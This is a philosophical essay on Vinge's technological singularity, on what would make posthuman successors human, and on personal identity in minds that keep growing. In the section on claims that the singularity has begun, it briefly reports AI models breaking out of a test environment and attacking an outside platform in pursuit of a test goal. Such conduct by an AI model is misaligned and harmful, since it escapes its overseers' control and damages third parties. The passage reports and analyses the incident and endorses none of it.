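Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the singularity, also describes it as a horizon, but of a different kind. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the surface from inside which not even light can escape. He asks how a brain limited to at most 10^19 calculations per second could imagine what "our future civilization" will think in 2099, when it can perform 10^60. He says "our" because he expects those minds to be human. He answers that we can reason about the far side of the singularity in the same way that physicists have learned a lot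 about black holes without visiting one. He adds that black holes give off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, which may carry coded information about what is inside. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) therefore calls seeing past the horizon "difficult rather than impossible".

The comparison to a black hole is apt in one way that Kurzweil does not mention. Light can enter a black hole but not escape it, so someone inside could still see the stars, though no one outside could see in. Similarly, a greater mind might understand us even if we could not understand it.

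Kurzweil's comparison to a black hole is about missing information, since light cannot escape from one. Vinge's claim is about what an observer can do with the information he has. The goldfish in Vinge's analogy can see the living room clearly but has no idea what the people in it are doing. Humans might likewise be able to watch everything that superintelligences did without understanding it. Vinge said that he took the word "singularity" from general relativity for the idea of a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, and he thought the word's greatest weakness was that it suggests this.

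In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly disputes the common picture of the singularity as the point where a graph of progress goes vertical. He calls that point a "traveling mirage". If something doubles every two years, then whenever you look, it was half its present size two years earlier and a quarter four years earlier. A chart scaled to fit the latest value therefore always looks flat for a long time and then steep at the right-hand edge. Anyone who had drawn one in 1800 could have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

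Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but replied that a doubling can matter far more at one time than at another. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, three doublings from 10 million nodes to 80 million changed daily life.

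A graph that really goes vertical on a fixed date needs growth of another kind. Yudkowsky gave a well-known illustration, which Hanson quoted on the Extropians list. Researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. If computers then do the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which the speed is infinite. Every observer would put that moment on the same date. Yudkowsky told the list that he had meant this only to illustrate feedback and didn't think it a plausible scenario.

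*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth in AI ability can't become vertical unless the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build, rapidly approaches zero. It also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical. If building chips and running experiments meant that each generation took at least a month, and each generation doubled a system's ability, that ability could still grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but the growth would never become vertical.

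None of this refutes Vinge, who predicted a limit to human understanding because greater minds would arrive, not because of the shape of a curve. Smooth change can still reach a threshold, just as steadily heated water starts to boil at a particular temperature.

### A chain of generations

Lorrey's picture is reassuring because everyone in it can see the next stretch of road, but it's unclear how much that would comfort someone who stays where she is.

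Imagine a family in which each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its parents, and suppose that anyone can understand minds up to twice as intelligent as her own. Hanson would object to ranking minds on a single scale, and the numbers are invented, but the argument needs only a limited reach and steps that add up. If the founder is at level 1, her descendants after n generations are at level 1.1^n. The seventh generation is at 1.95, so she can understand it. The eighth is at 2.14, and she can't. In general, if each step multiplies intelligence by s and a mind can understand others up to r times its own level, it can understand n generations ahead as long as

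s^n ≤ r.

Every member of the family can understand her descendants for seven generations. But the fiftieth generation is about 117 times as intelligent as the founder and far beyond her understanding, even though there is no sudden break between any generation and the next.

The family also shows why Lorrey is wrong to assume that foresight will keep up. With generations of 25 years, seeing seven generations ahead means seeing 175 years ahead. If later generations took only a year each, their members would still see seven generations ahead, but that would be just seven years. The horizon would still move forward as they advanced, but it would be fewer years away.

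Something like this has happened once already. The last common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees lived six or seven million years ago, roughly a quarter of a million generations. As far as anyone can tell, no mother since then has had a child who was a different kind of creature from herself. Yet no amount of teaching would have taught one of those ancestors algebra. Kelly illustrates how ordinary such a change can seem to those living through it with a story about cavemen around a fire. One excitedly announces that they are all talking, using words, and another asks if he has finished with that bone.

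Perhaps each generation could explain its ideas to the one before, until they reached the founder, but she would get only as much as her daughter could put into words. Although the daughter can understand the eighth generation, since her reach extends to level 2.2, she would be in the position of Roden's interpreters when she explained it to the founder.

The chain shows that a slow, smooth arrival would not by itself keep the future intelligible, but it doesn't prove that any such gap lies ahead of us. If David Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be understood, then r has no limit and the founder can follow all her descendants, given time.

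Damien Sullivan thought the bewilderment came from imagining oneself standing still while everything else moved. He found it implausible that the people causing the changes at the cutting edge could lose track of them. That is a fair reply as long as humans are at the cutting edge, or can improve their own minds as fast as the work requires. Reading the latest results keeps someone informed but may not extend what a present-day brain can understand.

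Hal Finney expected "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could while others hung back. Hanson answered that there have always been more ideas than a society can absorb. Vinge imagined something like a third world spread through every rich country, perhaps city block by city block. If altered and unaltered minds were ever divided this way, people on opposite sides of a street could disagree about whether the singularity had happened and both be right.

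### Claims that it has begun

Long before there was much AI, people claimed that the singularity had already happened. Vinge recalled that when he described a version in which humanity and its machines gradually grow into a single greater being, at an AI conference in 1982, someone in the audience said he thought this had happened centuries ago. Sullivan, who considered companies a kind of superintelligence, argued in 1998 that language, money, writing and law had brought about the singularity by making companies possible.

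The recent claims come from people who run AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Most of the essay is about speed. Altman argued that AI helps researchers build better AI, and that progress would be very different if they could do a decade's research in a year or a month. He called AI's current role a "larval version" of self-improvement, since no system was yet rewriting its own code without human help. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On that reading, it is a point of no return, not a limit on how far anyone can see.

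Altman clearly thought he could see far ahead. He predicted systems with novel insights for 2026 and suggested that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. The mathematical results of 2026 bear out the first forecast, which counts against the view that he had already passed an event horizon in Vinge's sense when he made it.

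Altman also wrote that the curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is Kelly's objection, but Altman uses it as a reason for calm. His two claims conflict, because if the steep part is always ahead, as Kelly and Lorrey think, then no one can be past it.

By July 2026, Sam Altman no longer described the singularity as gradual. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote the same in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. The post mentioned an incident that month in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither man said he could no longer understand what AI systems were doing, so both were probably talking about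 how capable the systems had become.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not show that the singularity had arrived. The models had been pursuing a task that people gave them. They had not set their own goals or sustained themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's points concern control, which is again different from understanding, because people can lose control of something they understand. The attack caught OpenAI by surprise, but investigators could afterwards describe what the models had done and explain it in ordinary terms, as an attempt to do well in a test.

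Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was more cautious in *Import AI 480*, where he described a start-up's use of AI to turn a conjecture in quantum physics into a theorem as an "evocative taste of the singularity". He meant that it was becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge, which is a claim about capability. Anthropic reported in *When intelligence learns to invent itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This measures speed only crudely, because more code need not mean more progress. The company thinks that no system can yet design and build its successor by itself, and that such a system is not inevitable.

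All these speakers use "singularity" roughly as philosophers now do. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses it to mean an intelligence explosion, and his definition doesn't mention whether anyone can understand what happens. A singularity in this sense could begin, and even finish, without reaching Vinge's limit.

### What would show that people had reached the limit

In *What is the Singularity?*, a reprint of his NASA paper, Vinge (1993) suggested signs that the singularity was approaching. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work until there was true technological unemployment. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace faster. In the 1960s, it had seemed easy to find ideas that would take decades to reach the general public. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he admitted that his imagination might just be fading with age. In 1998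 he added another sign, that the most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers.

His most interesting sign was about software. If programmers went on designing systems piece by piece, Vinge expected software to improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so every thousandfold gain in hardware would improve software by the same fixed amount. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and thought it would mean no singularity. But if the most powerful systems came to be best described in biological terms, he thought the singularity was probably on its way. Today's language models fit that description fairly well, since engineers train them on data instead of writing their rules by hand, and researchers then have to study the finished models to find out how they work.

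But these signs, like the claims of 2025 and 2026, measure speed and capability, not whether people can understand the change. Machines could take half of a country's jobs, for example, and people could still understand exactly how it had happened.

A test of understanding would have to look at what people can explain. Each year, researchers could pick some important results that AI systems had produced, give experts the systems' best explanations of them, and record how long it took before someone could apply each idea to a new case or say what would change if one of its assumptions were false. If the delays grew but people understood every result in the end, humanity would have a backlog caused by speed. If people still couldn't understand some results after decades, regardless of who taught them or how, that would look much more like Vinge's limit.

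Even then people might only be missing a concept that someone would think of later, as they were in Locke's day. Stronger evidence would come from people who had altered their own minds. Suppose they easily understood the results that others had failed to understand, agreed with one another about new cases, and still could not teach the results to anyone with an unaltered brain. A lack of time or teaching would no longer explain the failure, and the most likely remaining cause would be the brain itself. The altered people would have noticed only that some hard subjects had become easier.

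## In what senses could a successor be human?

Whether people who altered their minds in this way would still be human depends on what the word means. Besides its moral use, as in the prisoner's demand to his guards, "human" can say what kind of being someone is, and writers have meant several quite different things by that. Four cases bring out the differences:

- a woman, born in the ordinary way, who has greatly increased her abilities with drugs and brain implants;
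- an upload, which is a program that engineers made by scanning a man's brain in great detail and reproducing its workings on a computer;
- a girl whose family has rewritten its genes in laboratories for several generations;
- an AI that people designed and trained without copying anyone's brain.

The woman has undergone radical enhancement, which the philosopher Nicholas Agar defines in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) as adjusting human abilities to "levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Suppose that she and the other three all have thoughts no present-day human could understand. If having such thoughts were enough to make a being nonhuman, none of the four would be human in any sense.

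### Members of a species

The most familiar sense of "human" is biological. In 1942 the biologist Ernst Mayr defined species as "groups of actually or potentially interbreeding natural populations" that do not breed with other such groups. An individual doesn't have to breed to belong to a species, so a childless man is human because he comes from a human population. According to Roden, Agar applied Mayr's definition in *Humanity's End* (2010), holding that posthumans would appear when, and only when, radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between the enhanced and everyone else.

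The woman with the implants is human by this test, because her eggs are ordinary and she could have a child with a man who understood almost nothing she said. But behaviour can also prevent interbreeding. Some species of cricket produce hybrids in the laboratory but rarely in the wild, because females are attracted to the song of their own species. If enhanced people were attracted only to each other for many generations, they could become a separate species without any change that a doctor would notice. Custom alone rarely isolates a group that completely. Some religious communities have married among themselves for centuries, but enough people join or leave to keep them part of the general population.

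Whether the girl is human by Agar's test depends on details that have nothing to do with her mind. If the laboratory put the added genes on an extra pair of chromosomes, her children with an ordinary man would inherit an odd number of chromosomes and might be sterile, as mules usually are. If they were, she would not be human by this test, even if the extra chromosomes did nothing and she was no cleverer than her neighbours.

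The upload and the AI have no eggs or sperm, so they fail the breeding test. Roden thinks a world containing such beings needs a different test. Mayr's definition doesn't apply to anything that reproduces without sex, so biologists could not use it to tell when two groups of uploads had become different kinds. And if laboratories routinely moved genes between species, breeding barriers would do much less to keep populations apart than they did in the evolutionary past. The upload might even have children, if engineers had the scanned man's DNA sequence on file and could one day make sperm from it. Roden sees no reason to count only the natural routes by which new forms of life arise.

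These are good reasons for not relying on Mayr's definition in general, though it still gives a clear answer about the girl.

The philosopher David Hull treated membership of a species as a matter of ancestry. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), he argued that a species is a single thing spread out over space and time, like a family, rather than a kind of stuff, like gold. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, so if all the gold in the universe vanished and someone later made more of these atoms, there would be gold again. But a horse normally has to be born of horses. If horses died out and a similar animal evolved on another planet, it would not be a horse.

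On Hull's view, nothing the woman does to herself can take her out of the species, because she can't change who her ancestors were. The girl's species depends on what everyone else does, even if nothing about the girl herself differs. If a small group rewrites its genes and stops having children with the rest, the lineage has branched and she belongs to the new branch. If all of humanity rewrites its genes together, the lineage hasn't branched, and a biologist who counts species by their branchings would still call her *Homo sapiens*.

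An upload has no biological parents, but it is copied from a human being. Hull thought that things other than organisms could form lineages, and in *Science as a Process* (1988) he traced the descent of scientific ideas. So the upload continues a human line in one sense, although not the line that biologists call *Homo sapiens*. The AI's connection is looser, since people made it but did not copy it from any one person.

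### A human nature

People who ask whether a superintelligence would be human usually want to know whether its mind would be like ours, not whether it would have human genes. Comparing its mind to ours assumes that human minds are alike in some way.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defended that assumption in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from its genes, not its environment. He used the name "Factor X" for what is left of a person without accidental traits such as skin colour, class and talents. Factor X is the whole that reason, language, emotion and consciousness form together, and every human has the genes that allow it to develop. Fukuyama mainly wanted it to explain why all people deserve respect, but it is also an account of what kind of being a human is.

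His insistence on the whole avoids a problem with simpler accounts. In a guide to the main positions in this debate, published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher defines humanism as any view that privileges humans over other forms of life, usually because of a special faculty such as reason, intelligence or autonomy. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, mostly value the same faculties and want more of them. If reason were what made someone human, a superintelligent AI would be human, and more clearly so than a newborn baby.

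Factor X doesn't have that consequence, but it is hard to apply. The woman was born with it and still has the genes. If her implants improved her reasoning a thousandfold but didn't change her capacity for grief and jealousy, it is unclear whether she would still have Factor X, because Fukuyama doesn't say how much its parts can change. The girl is the sort of case he feared most, since her family has rewritten the genes that Factor X depends on. If a program can be conscious, the upload might have every faculty on his list, but it has no genes. Fukuyama found it hard to see how a machine could ever have human emotions, so he would presumably have excluded the AI.

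Hull thought no such nature existed. In *On Human Nature* (1986) he argued that variation is a normal feature of a species, and that natural selection could not work without it. People have different blood groups, for example, and nobody thinks those with group O are better specimens of humanity than those with group B. Even if every living person shared a trait that no other animal had, that would be a temporary result of history, and a child born without the trait tomorrow would still be human. Language is the most popular candidate for such a trait, but babies have not learned any, and some people with severe brain damage never will.

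Fukuyama could reply that he spoke of what is *typical* of humans. Having two legs remains typical of humans however many people have lost one. But a man who loses a leg does not become less human, so lacking a typical trait doesn't show that someone isn't human. Likewise, the woman's untypical mind doesn't show that she isn't human. A list of typical traits could still be very useful for describing how different a population of successors was from us, but it couldn't settle whether any one of them was human.

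Roden (2018) argues in *Disconnection at the Limit* that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is, so it is best to get by without it.

### Going beyond limits

Ray Kurzweil also believes that humans have an essential trait, but he expects any successor to share it. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that our ability to reach beyond our limits makes us human, rather than the limits themselves. People did not stay on the ground, or even on the planet, and he doesn't think they must keep their present biology to remain human. He expects future machines to be human too, even though they won't be biological.

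Kurzweil challenges anyone who disagrees to say where the line between human and posthuman is. A man with an artificial heart is still human, and so is a man with a brain implant. So, presumably, is a man with two implants, or with ten microscopic robots among his neurons. It would be absurd to say he is human with up to 650 million of these robots and posthuman with one more.

This shows only that there is no sharp line between human and nonhuman. Someone with a full head of hair does not go bald by losing one hair, yet some people are bald. Similarly, the ancestors we share with chimpanzees were not human, although the change from them to us was gradual.

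Reaching beyond limits is a poor test of whether an individual is human. A monk who wants only to live as his order has always lived is as human as an astronaut. By that test, an ambitious alien with no connection to Earth would be human, but an AI that wanted to prove one theorem and then stop would not. Kurzweil would probably answer that he is describing our species and what comes from it. In that case, a successor would count as human mainly because it descended from us, and its striving would matter little.

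On Kurzweil's view, successors also cannot stop being human by improving themselves, since every improvement overcomes another limit. This is a choice about how to use the word "human" rather than a discovery about the future. It gives no reassurance to someone who worries that her descendants will have no sense of humour.

The philosopher Andy Clark argues more carefully for a similar conclusion. He calls people "natural-born cyborgs" because they have always built tools into their thinking. If you do a long calculation on paper, the marks on the page hold intermediate results that your memory might otherwise have held, so Clark regards them as part of your thinking. He considers brain implants a continuation of this ancient practice. In a passage that Roden quotes, he writes that to appreciate this is to "cease to believe in any posthuman future".

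Roden accepts almost all of this argument, but not its conclusion. If tools and languages gave humans their present way of thinking, new tools could take it away. Natural selection produced the first reptiles, and it also produced mammals from some of their relatives. In the same way, the process that made us what we are need not always produce the same sort of thing.

### Thinking of oneself as human

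David Brin, a physicist and novelist who was one of the thirteen commentators on Vinge in 1998, considered whether artificial beings far more capable than people might replace them. He wondered whether people could design such successors to think of themselves as human. On this approach, parents or makers can hand on their humanity, as they can a surname or a religion.

Thinking of oneself as human involves more than saying so. Companies train their chatbots to tell users that they are AI systems, and could train them to say they are human without changing much else about them. Someone who thinks of herself as human regards the inventor of writing as one of her own people, and may feel ashamed of the slave trade in a way that she would not if another species had been responsible. An AI could perhaps think of itself as human in this sense, and so could the other three.

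It would matter whether successors thought of themselves as human. An adopted boy really does belong to his family, partly because he and his parents think of him as belonging to it. If humanity is a community with a shared history, successors might join it in the same way. But adoption takes more than the child's opinion. A stranger who sincerely called himself the couple's son would not become one. Self-identification also doesn't change descent, so a son who disowned his parents would still be their descendant.

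In his contribution to the posts by Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey treated it as almost a law of nature that people would go on calling themselves human, however intelligent they became. He added that they might also apply the word to more primitive forms of life, as long as the two could communicate in some way. For Lorrey, then, "human" means something like "one of those I can talk to", so who counts as human depends on who is speaking.

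His view has some historical support, since the Inuit of the Arctic and the Diné, or Navajo, of the American Southwest both use names for themselves that mean "people". But these names also show how little an outsider can learn from such a word. The enhanced woman and her unaltered neighbours could each call themselves human and deny that the other side is, without disagreeing about any biological or psychological fact.

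### Roden's Wide Human

Roden wanted a way to tell when a successor had stopped being human without relying on breeding, a fixed human nature or anyone's opinion. He treats being human as belonging to a larger whole, as a hand belongs to a body.

He distinguishes two uses of the word "human". Members of *Homo sapiens* are *narrowly* human. The *Wide Human* is the whole network of people, tools, domestic animals, languages, cities and institutions that depend on one another. Anything is *widely* human for as long as it depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to the network's operation.

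Roden thinks in terms of a network for two reasons. The first is that people and their technology now need each other. A city or a financial market would stop without people, much as an animal would die without its vital organs, and people could not do long division without the numerals and methods they learned from others. The second is that technology helped to make people what they are. After some populations began keeping cattle for milk, genes that let adults digest milk spread among them. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has suggested that language had a similar effect on a larger scale. In his account, when our ancestors began to use simple symbols, those who learned them easily had an advantage, and brains evolved to be better at learning them. Roden concludes that if posthumans ever appear, they will come from the network as a whole, not just from human bodies.

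So he needs an idea of descent that is not limited to having children. Roden (2011), in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, calls descent through sexual reproduction *narrow*. He defines *wide* descent recursively, which means that the definition first says what counts as a starting point and then says how to get from one case to the next. In the published version, something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process that

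- (A) some part of the Wide Human caused, or
- (B) a wide human descendant caused.

Suppose that engineers build an AI, which designs a better AI, which designs a better one. The first is a wide descendant by clause A, because the engineers are part of the Wide Human. The second is a wide descendant by clause B, because the first caused it, and so is the third, because the second caused it. After a million generations, the latest AI would still be our wide descendant, even if no person had a direct part in making it. The definition of "ancestor" works the same way: your parents are your ancestors, and so is any parent of an ancestor.

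A wide descendant need not be human in either sense. Roden's *disconnection thesis* states when it has ceased to be. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if

- (I) it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- (II) it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Roden compares this to an animal going feral. A posthuman could function and replicate outside the human network. By 2018 he had added that only agents can disconnect, since otherwise every ruin and discarded mobile phone would count as posthuman. He counts a system as an agent if it maintains itself and can exploit its surroundings to survive. It doesn't have to reason or be a person.

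Roden writes of technical "alteration" rather than "enhancement" because successors might not be improved people. Nick Bostrom defined a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as health or intellect, far beyond what any current human could attain without new technology. By that definition, an otherwise ordinary woman who stayed healthy until she was 300 would be posthuman. Roden's counterexample is the Borg, a collective in the television series *Star Trek* whose members have lost most of their capacity for independent thought but are extremely powerful together. The Borg seem thoroughly posthuman, although joining them means losing the kind of capacity that Bostrom expects posthumans to have in abundance.

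Roden thinks his thesis makes a human essence unnecessary, though he does not claim that it disproves one. He argues separately that our best explanations of how order arises do not rely on essences. Natural selection shapes a species by favouring some of its varied members over others, without an ideal pattern to guide it. He borrows the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's idea of a *flat ontology*, in which the world contains only particular things, some small and some very large. Cells, species and the Wide Human are all particular things in this sense.

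The argument is not conclusive, because someone could accept all this biology and still think that humans share some property without which they would not be human. But Roden does not need to settle that question, because if disconnection is a good account of ceasing to be human, it applies whether or not humans have such an essential property.

### Toothbrushes and hermits

"Your toothbrush is wide human, as are you and your pet pig," Roden writes. A toothbrush depends on people to make it, and it contributes to the network by keeping their teeth clean. Calling it human sounds absurd mainly because "human" normally picks out individuals of a certain kind. But the toothbrush is human in the way a hair on your head is, as a part of something human rather than as a human itself. A successor that is widely human therefore belongs to the network, but it need not be anything like a person.

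A successor could easily count as widely human. Roden pointed out that the AI systems of his day needed people to build and maintain them and human artefacts to power them. The same would be true of a superintelligence that ran in a data centre, relied on engineers to replace its broken chips, and designed medicines in return. It would be widely human in the same sense as a toothbrush, even if nobody understood its thoughts.

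A superintelligence that took electricity and gave nothing back is harder to classify. It depends on the network but doesn't contribute to it, so strictly by the definition it isn't widely human. If it had once been useful and stopped after an upgrade, it would seem to be posthuman by clause I. But it can't function outside the network, so it hasn't gone feral. Roden's descriptions of belonging and leaving don't quite match, so the status of such a parasite is unclear.

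People who live in isolation raise a deeper problem. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia some ten thousand years ago, and its inhabitants then had no outside contact until Europeans arrived. They neither depended on anything that happened in Egypt or China nor contributed to it, and they had a separate network with its own languages and tools. Roden's thesis does not make them posthuman, because the sea, rather than a technical alteration, separated them. So either there were at least two Wide Humans at the time, or the Wide Human was not a single connected thing.

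The clause about technical alteration doesn't always help. A few thousand ordinary people could leave on a spacecraft with farms, workshops, a reactor and machines that can copy every part of the ship, and never communicate with Earth again. Technology would have made it possible for them to leave the network.

Roden could say that the colonists are not posthuman because nobody altered them, only their equipment, but the same reasoning would exclude an AI that breaks away because someone gives it mines, power stations and chip factories without changing the AI itself. That should be a clear case of disconnection. In 2018 he wrote that the alteration must be to the beings' powers, but the ship adds to the colonists' powers just as the factories add to the AI's.

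Roden might say instead that the colonists took a piece of the Wide Human with them, which is surely the natural description. But he would then have to explain why the colonists' machinery is a piece of the human network while the AI's machinery is a new and nonhuman one. The obvious explanation is that there are people on the ship. If he accepts this, his account of the wide sense relies on the narrow sense, or on some likeness to us, to decide the cases that matter.

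Clause II also has an odd consequence. If a feral machine used a stored human genome to create a baby, the baby would be posthuman, however ordinary she was, because she would be a wide descendant of a posthuman. If she later lived and worked among humans, she would still be posthuman, but she would also be widely human because she would depend on the network and contribute to it.

The account is still useful because it gives a plain answer in the case that worries many people, a population of machines that no longer needs us for anything, and it identifies what has changed. But it is better understood as an account of independence than of what "human" means.

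### When being beyond understanding matters

The four test cases were all equally far beyond human understanding, but the accounts give them very different results.

| Sense of "human" | Enhanced woman | Upload | Engineered girl | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayr's breeding population, as Agar uses it | Yes, unless a lasting barrier to breeding develops | No | Only if she belongs to a group that can and does breed with others | No |
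| Hull's lineage | Yes | No, though it continues a human line by copying | Yes, unless her group has branched off | No |
| Fukuyama's Factor X | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Kurzweil's reaching beyond limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it shares the urge |
| Self-description | If she thinks so | If it thinks so | If she thinks so | If it thinks so |
| Roden's Wide Human | While she depends on the network and contributes | The same | The same | The same |

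Few of these entries would change if the four were perfectly easy to understand. The upload would still have no eggs or sperm, and the woman would still have the same ancestors. An AI that wanted only to build park benches might be simpler to understand than any person, but that would not make it a member of *Homo sapiens*. Vinge's conclusion that an age of incomprehensible minds would be a posthuman age therefore needs a further premise about what makes someone human.

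Roden himself once treated the two ideas as one. In his 2011 abstract, he used "the disconnection thesis" to name the possibility that posthuman lives might be beyond our understanding or our values. In the later essay, the thesis is about independence, and incomprehensibility is only one way that independence might come about.

A change in communication could separate a successor from human society. People make promises, sign contracts and argue in sentences, and Roden suggests that the ability to think in sentences may limit who can take part in human society. Suppose that some people began to share their thoughts through a kind of virtual reality made of continuously changing images. A letter is the same letter in any typeface, but in this medium the slightest change of shade would change the meaning, so the thoughts people shared might be impossible to put into words. They might gradually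 stop using language, until they could no longer take part in our society or we in theirs.

Roden compares this to a new species splitting from an old one. It could take many lifetimes, and it might remain incomplete if some of the users could still manage a conversation. But on his account they would be posthuman only once they could live without the rest of us. Many things belong to the network without understanding it or being understood by it, as dogs have for thousands of years.

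A failure of understanding could matter to Agar's test for a similar reason. Couples usually have to get along before they have children, so if enhanced and unenhanced people could not hold a conversation, they might stop having children together. That barrier to breeding, rather than the failure of understanding itself, would then make them separate species.

On an account like Fukuyama's, whether a successor is human is more closely connected to whether we can understand it. People understand one another partly by assuming that others want and fear much the same things as they do. If a successor's ordinary behaviour made no sense to us, for example if we could not tell what it was trying to avoid, this would be evidence that it lacked the feelings typical of humans. But not every failure to understand is evidence of this. Most parents of mathematicians can't follow their children's work,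 yet they don't wonder whether their children are human, because they know them well in other ways.

*The King of Weird Futures*, a review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life*, objects that the strangest successors may well arise inside the Wide Human rather than outside it. Animals on remote islands diverge from their relatives because they are cut off, but new technology spreads around the world quickly, and most of the resources for developing it are inside the network. The review is probably right about where strangeness will come from. This doesn't refute Roden, because he doesn't claim that posthumans must be stranger than whatever stays behind. But it means that people could be surrounded by minds they don't understand even if all of those minds are widely human.

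A lack of understanding causes the most difficulty when we try to find out which description applies. If a superintelligence said that it thought of itself as human, we would need to know what it meant by "human", and it might be using a concept of humanity that it could not explain to us.

Roden's account has an even more basic difficulty of this kind. In a 2018 paper, he imagines a *hyperplastic* agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body or structure without losing the ability to make more. Many philosophers hold that mental states depend on physical ones but that nobody can work out the mental states from the physical facts. If they are right, a hyperplastic agent could not tell before changing itself what it would believe or want afterwards. Roden argues that it would therefore have no use for ideas such as belief and desire, and that we could not use them to interpret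 it.

Roden argues that we might be unable to recognise such a being as an agent, though he does not claim that one is possible in a world like ours. Only agents can disconnect, so if we could not recognise it as an agent, we could not tell whether a disconnection had taken place. Roden admits that his thesis gives no criteria for deciding. An engineer could check whether the machinery still drew power from the grid, but she would not know whether it contained an agent that could leave.

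## Would a person who grew into such a mind still be the same person?

Suppose the woman with the brain implants goes on improving her mind for thousands of years. She can't change who her ancestors were, so on Hull's account she stays human, but she might not stay the same person. When a man comes home from a war "a different person", he is still married to his wife and still owes the bank money, because he is the same man. Philosophers call this kind of sameness *numerical identity*. If her growth destroyed it, the woman would at some point cease to exist, and someone else would be living in her place.

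### Vinge's growing mind

This problem worried Vinge even in the best future he could imagine, where people become their own successors and nobody has to die. In 1993 Vinge reasoned as follows:

1. A mind whose capacity never increases can't live forever, because within a few thousand years it would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop".
2. So a mind that is to live indefinitely must grow.
3. Once it has grown great enough and looks back, it may feel no kinship with what it was.

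Counting a mind's possible states can't justify the first step. A memory of only 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible states, or about 10^301, and three thousand years contain only about 10^11 seconds, so even a very small mind could last that long without repeating a state. Vinge must have meant that its life would become repetitive in the ordinary sense, with the same jokes and the same quarrels. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already argued for this in *The Makropulos Case* (1973), about a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has been 42 for three hundred years. Williams thought that everything that could happen to a woman of her character had already happened to her, and that her boredom was the natural result.

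Running such a mind faster would only bring the problem on sooner. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge considered people who copy their minds into computers and gain only speed. He wrote that even immortality would keep them within "the compass of the original blueprint". At a million times human speed, they would experience three thousand years in about 26 hours.

But a mind of fixed size can also make room for new experiences by forgetting old ones. A man could be a fisherman for a century, forget most of it, and then spend a century as a judge. His life wouldn't repeat itself, though less and less would remain of the person who began it. Vinge's argument leaves out this possibility, and so does Bostrom (2008) in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, where he remarks in a note that an extremely long life needs continued mental growth to avoid becoming static or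 repetitive. Growth is necessary only for someone who wants new experiences while still remembering the old ones.

### Links and chains

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the most useful account of what forgetting and growth would do to a person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he began with direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief or desire. *Connectedness* means that such connections hold, and it comes in degrees. It is strong if there are at least half as many connections as hold from one day to the next in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Continuity* means that there is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

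In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid told a story about a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag, and ends his life as a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers capturing the flag and not the flogging. The general therefore has no direct memory of being the boy, though a chain of memories connects him to the boy through the officer.

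Over a long enough life, such a chain could connect two people who have almost nothing in common. Suppose that 99 percent of the woman's traits and memories survive each year, and new ones replace the rest. After n years the share of the originals that remains is

0.99^n,

which is about 0.0066 after 500 years, or less than 1 percent. Yet on every birthday she is almost exactly as she was the year before, and a friend who saw her every week would never notice a break.

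The calculation probably overstates the loss, because it assumes that every trait is equally likely to fade. A habit that has lasted fifty years often lasts another fifty. If a tenth of her traits never faded, about a tenth of the original would remain after 500 years, possibly including her sense of humour.

Vinge described a different case, in which the later being would be "everything the original was, but vastly more". It would have lost nothing, but the original would be only a small part of it. If the woman forgets nothing and her mind grows by 1 percent a year, after 500 years it will be about 145 times its original size.

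| Years | Loss: originals that survive | Dilution: originals that survive | Dilution: originals as a share of the whole mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| 70 | 49% | 100% | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 100% | 14% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 100% | 0.7% |

In both cases, less than a hundredth of the final mind was there at the start. After loss, the woman has probably forgotten her first love affair, but after dilution she can still remember it, along with 144 times as much else.

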